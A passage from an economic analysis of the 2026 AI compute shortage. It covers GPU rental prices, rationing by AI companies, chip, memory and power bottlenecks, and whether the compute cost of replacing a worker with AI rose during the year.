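The two growth rates measure different things. The 3.4 applies to a single model throughout, while Google could switch to models that need less compute. Google also produced all those tokens, so its chips must have kept up. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. If so, when capacity grows 3.4 times a year, the work it can do grows about tenfold, and use could have grown that fast without any shortage.

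Emberson and Sevilla's estimate of potential demand is more informative because it doesn't depend on growth rates. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as staff at Meta or Apple do, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With the longest prompts, the top of that range is eight times what the chips could produce.

### What happened to rents

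Rental prices are more direct evidence of a shortage, because they rise when renters compete for the same chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026.

Short-term rents rose much further. The table uses figures from Ornn, a compute trading platform whose index tracks completed rentals. The spring figures come from The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* and are for an unspecified Blackwell chip, probably the B200. The August and September figures come from 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November figures come from SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, and the November peaks are calculated from the reported percentage falls. The last figures come from Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*.

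| 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | – | – | $2.75 |
| April | – | – | $4.08 |
| August 7 | $2.69 | – | – |
| September 7 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| November peak | – | about $7.77 | about $9.95 |
| Late November | – | $6.53 | $9.07 |
| Early December | – | – | $8.92 |

The price of renting Blackwell chips more than tripled in ten months. The H100, which came out in 2022, cost 22% more to rent in September than a month earlier, although old chips usually lose value when better ones arrive. Customers also went back to the A100, which dates from 2020. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that renters were using 90% of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74% in March.

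The size of the rise in rents depends on the index. Between early September and early December, B200 rents rose 40% on Ornn's index but only 20%, from $5.52 to $6.62, on SemiAnalysis's, as Сизов reported. Advertised prices can also be higher than what renters pay. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

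In late November, several outlets reported that SpaceX, which rents out chips on a large scale, had cut its prices. The reports came from a note that SemiAnalysis sent its clients that week (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). SpaceX had been charging small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for Blackwell chips and lowered this to $10 to $12, about what Anthropic and Google pay. This ended the premium that small customers had paid because they couldn't find chips elsewhere. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

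Elon Musk replied that SpaceX's average GPU rental price was still rising. He said small deployments were getting cheaper but some large, tightly connected clusters cost more (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026).

A new US rule probably caused part of the November dip. It stops Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which frees those chips for other customers. Ornn's head of markets called the dip a one-time decrease. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also described a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of rented servers they didn't need. Even so, a B200 in early December cost about three times what a Blackwell chip had cost in February.

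### Where the rationed work went

AI companies reserved compute for more valuable uses, much as Smith predicts. In spring 2026 OpenAI announced it would close Sora, its video app, partly to free compute for coding and business tools. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was shelving projects for lack of compute. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant, and Anthropic temporarily offered double usage outside peak hours.

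People don't seem to have taken over the work when AI was rationed. GitHub customers who hit the new limits had to wait or switch to another model. The software company Retool moved from Anthropic to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down. The Decoder reported many cases of rationing but none of a customer hiring people instead.

This isn't surprising, because companies that run short of compute drop the least valuable uses first, and most of those aren't worth a person's wage either. For example, someone who made video clips with Sora for fun won't hire a camera crew instead. The patient in Smith's example also has only one AI and one doctor to choose from, while real customers can choose a cheaper AI. Emberson and Sevilla expect most users to do that in a shortage, while coders and others who will pay for the largest models keep using them.

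Scarce compute sends work to people only when AI costs too much for a job that is still worth a person's wage. Epoch AI's capacity estimates imply that one chip produces about 530,000 output tokens an hour with the longest prompts. At a rent of $9 an hour, that is $17 per million tokens. If an hour of someone's routine work takes an AI 100,000 output tokens, the compute costs $1.70, less than any worker in a rich country can live on. Work that takes a hundred times as many tokens would cost $170 an hour, and many people would do it for less. Even November's high rents could therefore protect only work that takes AI a great deal of compute.

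### How long the bottlenecks last

Smith's main reason for expecting a lasting limit is Rock's Law, which implies that the cost of a chip plant rises by about 19% a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chip makers' budgets grow at a similar rate, they can afford more new plants each year even though each one costs more.

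The more immediate problem is that a new plant usually takes two to four years to build and bring into full production, so plants begun during the 2026 shortage will mostly help from 2028 onward. Existing plants can still raise output. JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027.

Memory is made in similar plants, and its supply takes about as long to expand. Manufacturers can switch production lines to the memory that AI servers need, but that leaves less for other buyers. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading toward four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data center operators delayed or canceled projects in response. SemiAnalysis points out that the memory shortage therefore also reduced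 the supply of compute indirectly, because operators held back chips they could otherwise have installed.

Electrical equipment and power can take even longer to get. Buyers of large transformers often wait two to four years, buyers of gas turbines can wait longer, and a new connection to the US grid often takes four years or more. The head of the cloud company Vultr said in April that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* also cites delays from permits, local opposition and a shortage of electricians and plumbers.

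Companies can work around some of these shortages. The chip company SambaNova sells air-cooled machines that fit into buildings telecom companies already have (Anthony, 2026, *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*).

Construction is also further along than these delays suggest. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 40 campuses in advanced construction that should deliver more than 24 gigawatts in 2027. Most were more than half finished in October. By SemiAnalysis's figures, 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 GB300 chips, so these campuses alone could run more than 11 million. That is over three times the number of GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Ontiveros and colleagues forecast 43 gigawatts in total for 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25.

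Their article supports the view that the shortage is a construction delay, but they also warn that it could move to chips once the buildings are ready. Every bottleneck on the list is temporary, but compute could stay scarce for years if a new one appears whenever an old one ends. Bank of America's analysts expect demand to exceed supply through at least 2029, while a senior trader at Goldman Sachs sees oversupply as the biggest medium-term risk, ahead of power and permits.

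Money may limit compute for longer than shortages of chips, memory or power. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year, which it can do while its share of the world's chips is growing. Once the largest AI companies use most of those chips, growth at that pace would require total spending to more than double each year, which is feasible only if AI speeds up the whole economy. Still, the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

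### Does cheaper AI use up the new chips?

In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient use of coal would lead people to burn more of it, because coal would become worth using for more things. Many investors expect cheaper AI to raise total demand for compute in the same way. If demand rises enough, rents stay high however many chips companies build.

Greater use of AI doesn't by itself raise spending on it. If the price of a token halves and people use 50% more tokens, they spend 25% less. Something like this seems to have happened in the autumn of 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that AI use had surged while growth in spending on it had slowed sharply, and that the heaviest users were slowing down fastest.

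The data come from Ramp, which manages expenses for tens of thousands of American businesses. Their spending on tokens rose 42% in July, then only 1.5% over August and September together and 1.65% in October. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks that much business work doesn't need a smarter model, so once AI is good enough for the job, lower prices don't increase demand much. That would count against Smith's expectation that a richer society will keep finding valuable work for AI. But spending picked up in the week to November 15, as SpaceX资讯 noted. Businesses spent 12% more than a month earlier, buying 27% more tokens at an 11% lower price. These data cover only a few months and businesses in one country, so they can't show what will happen in the long run.

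High rents could protect people in another way, by acting as a brake on automation. The more businesses automate, the more they pay for compute, until the next job is no longer worth automating. SemiAnalysis thinks this brake is weak. It argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents have a long way to climb before customers cut back. But that is a return on good uses, such as SemiAnalysis's own coding and data work. The brake works on the least valuable uses, where the return is barely above the cost, and the end of Sora suggests that it does work there. (SemiAnalysis also sells data on the rental market and helps to arrange rentals.)

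### When the shortage is energy or land

Unlike a shortage of chips, a shortage of electricity raises the doctor's heating bill, and it could put people in the position of Smith's horses.

At 2026 chip rental prices, data centers could far outbid households for power. A B300, a chip of the same generation as the GB300, rented for $10.85 an hour on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If it needs about 2.1 kilowatts, as the GB300 does, an owner whose chip sat idle for lack of power would gain by paying up to about $5 per kilowatt-hour, many times what American households pay. Few owners have to pay that much, because utilities can build more capacity and regulators control many household rates. But if chips became plentiful and power did not, people would have to compete with bids that high.

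An energy shortage therefore both helps and hurts workers. It limits how much work AI can do, which raises the maximum employers will pay people, but it also raises the cost of living. Smith now favors limits on the energy and land that data centers may use. These would still restrict AI work but would avoid most of the increase in living costs, because they would reserve some power and land for people. They would also take effect sooner than a natural shortage, and some Americans are already pressing for them. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) lists local opposition and the results of the November elections among the new risks to data center construction.

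One country's limits on data centers may not protect its workers much, though, because anyone with an internet connection can use a data center abroad. Chinese companies were running their AI on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia until the US government stopped them. A country that limited its own data centers would also have to restrict the use of foreign ones, or its employers would buy AI from abroad.

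### Did replacing a worker get cheaper?

The wage ceiling depends on the replication cost, which is the rent on compute multiplied by the amount of compute needed. In 2026 the rent rose while the amount needed fell. Nobody publishes an index of the replication cost, so the table below is a rough calculation made for this report. It combines the change in rent on the same kind of chip with an assumed rate of algorithmic improvement, the factor of 3 a year that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

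| Rent | Period | Change in rent | Change in compute needed | Change in replication cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% | −37% | −13% |
| B200 (SemiAnalysis) | September to December 2026 | +20% | −24% | −9% |
| B200 (Ornn) | September to December 2026 | +40% | −24% | +6% |
| Blackwell (Ornn) | February to December 2026 | +224% | −60% | +30% |

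The compute cost of replacing a worker may have stopped falling in 2026, and it probably rose for anyone who rented chips at short notice. This result depends on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve, an assumption based on test scores from 2024 and 2025. If the compute needed for ordinary jobs only halved each year, the cost rose at least slightly in every row.

Employers who buy AI by the token did not face the same increase. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48% while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. That average can fall because customers switch to cheaper models, so it doesn't show how the price of a fixed level of capability changed. Gundlach and colleagues found that this price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If that rate continued, the price fell by a factor of about 4 to 7 between February and December, even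 as Blackwell rents tripled.

The two findings are compatible if AI companies absorbed the difference. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips also thinks the gap between what AI costs to provide and what customers pay has been widening. Customers could lose part of the saving if the price war ends.

Scarcity can protect wages over the long run only if chip rents keep rising as they did in 2026. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a job by two-thirds each year, rents must triple each year to keep the wage ceiling where it is. A Blackwell chip that rented for $2.75 an hour in February 2026 would have to rent for about $74 an hour in February 2029 and about $220 an hour in February 2030.
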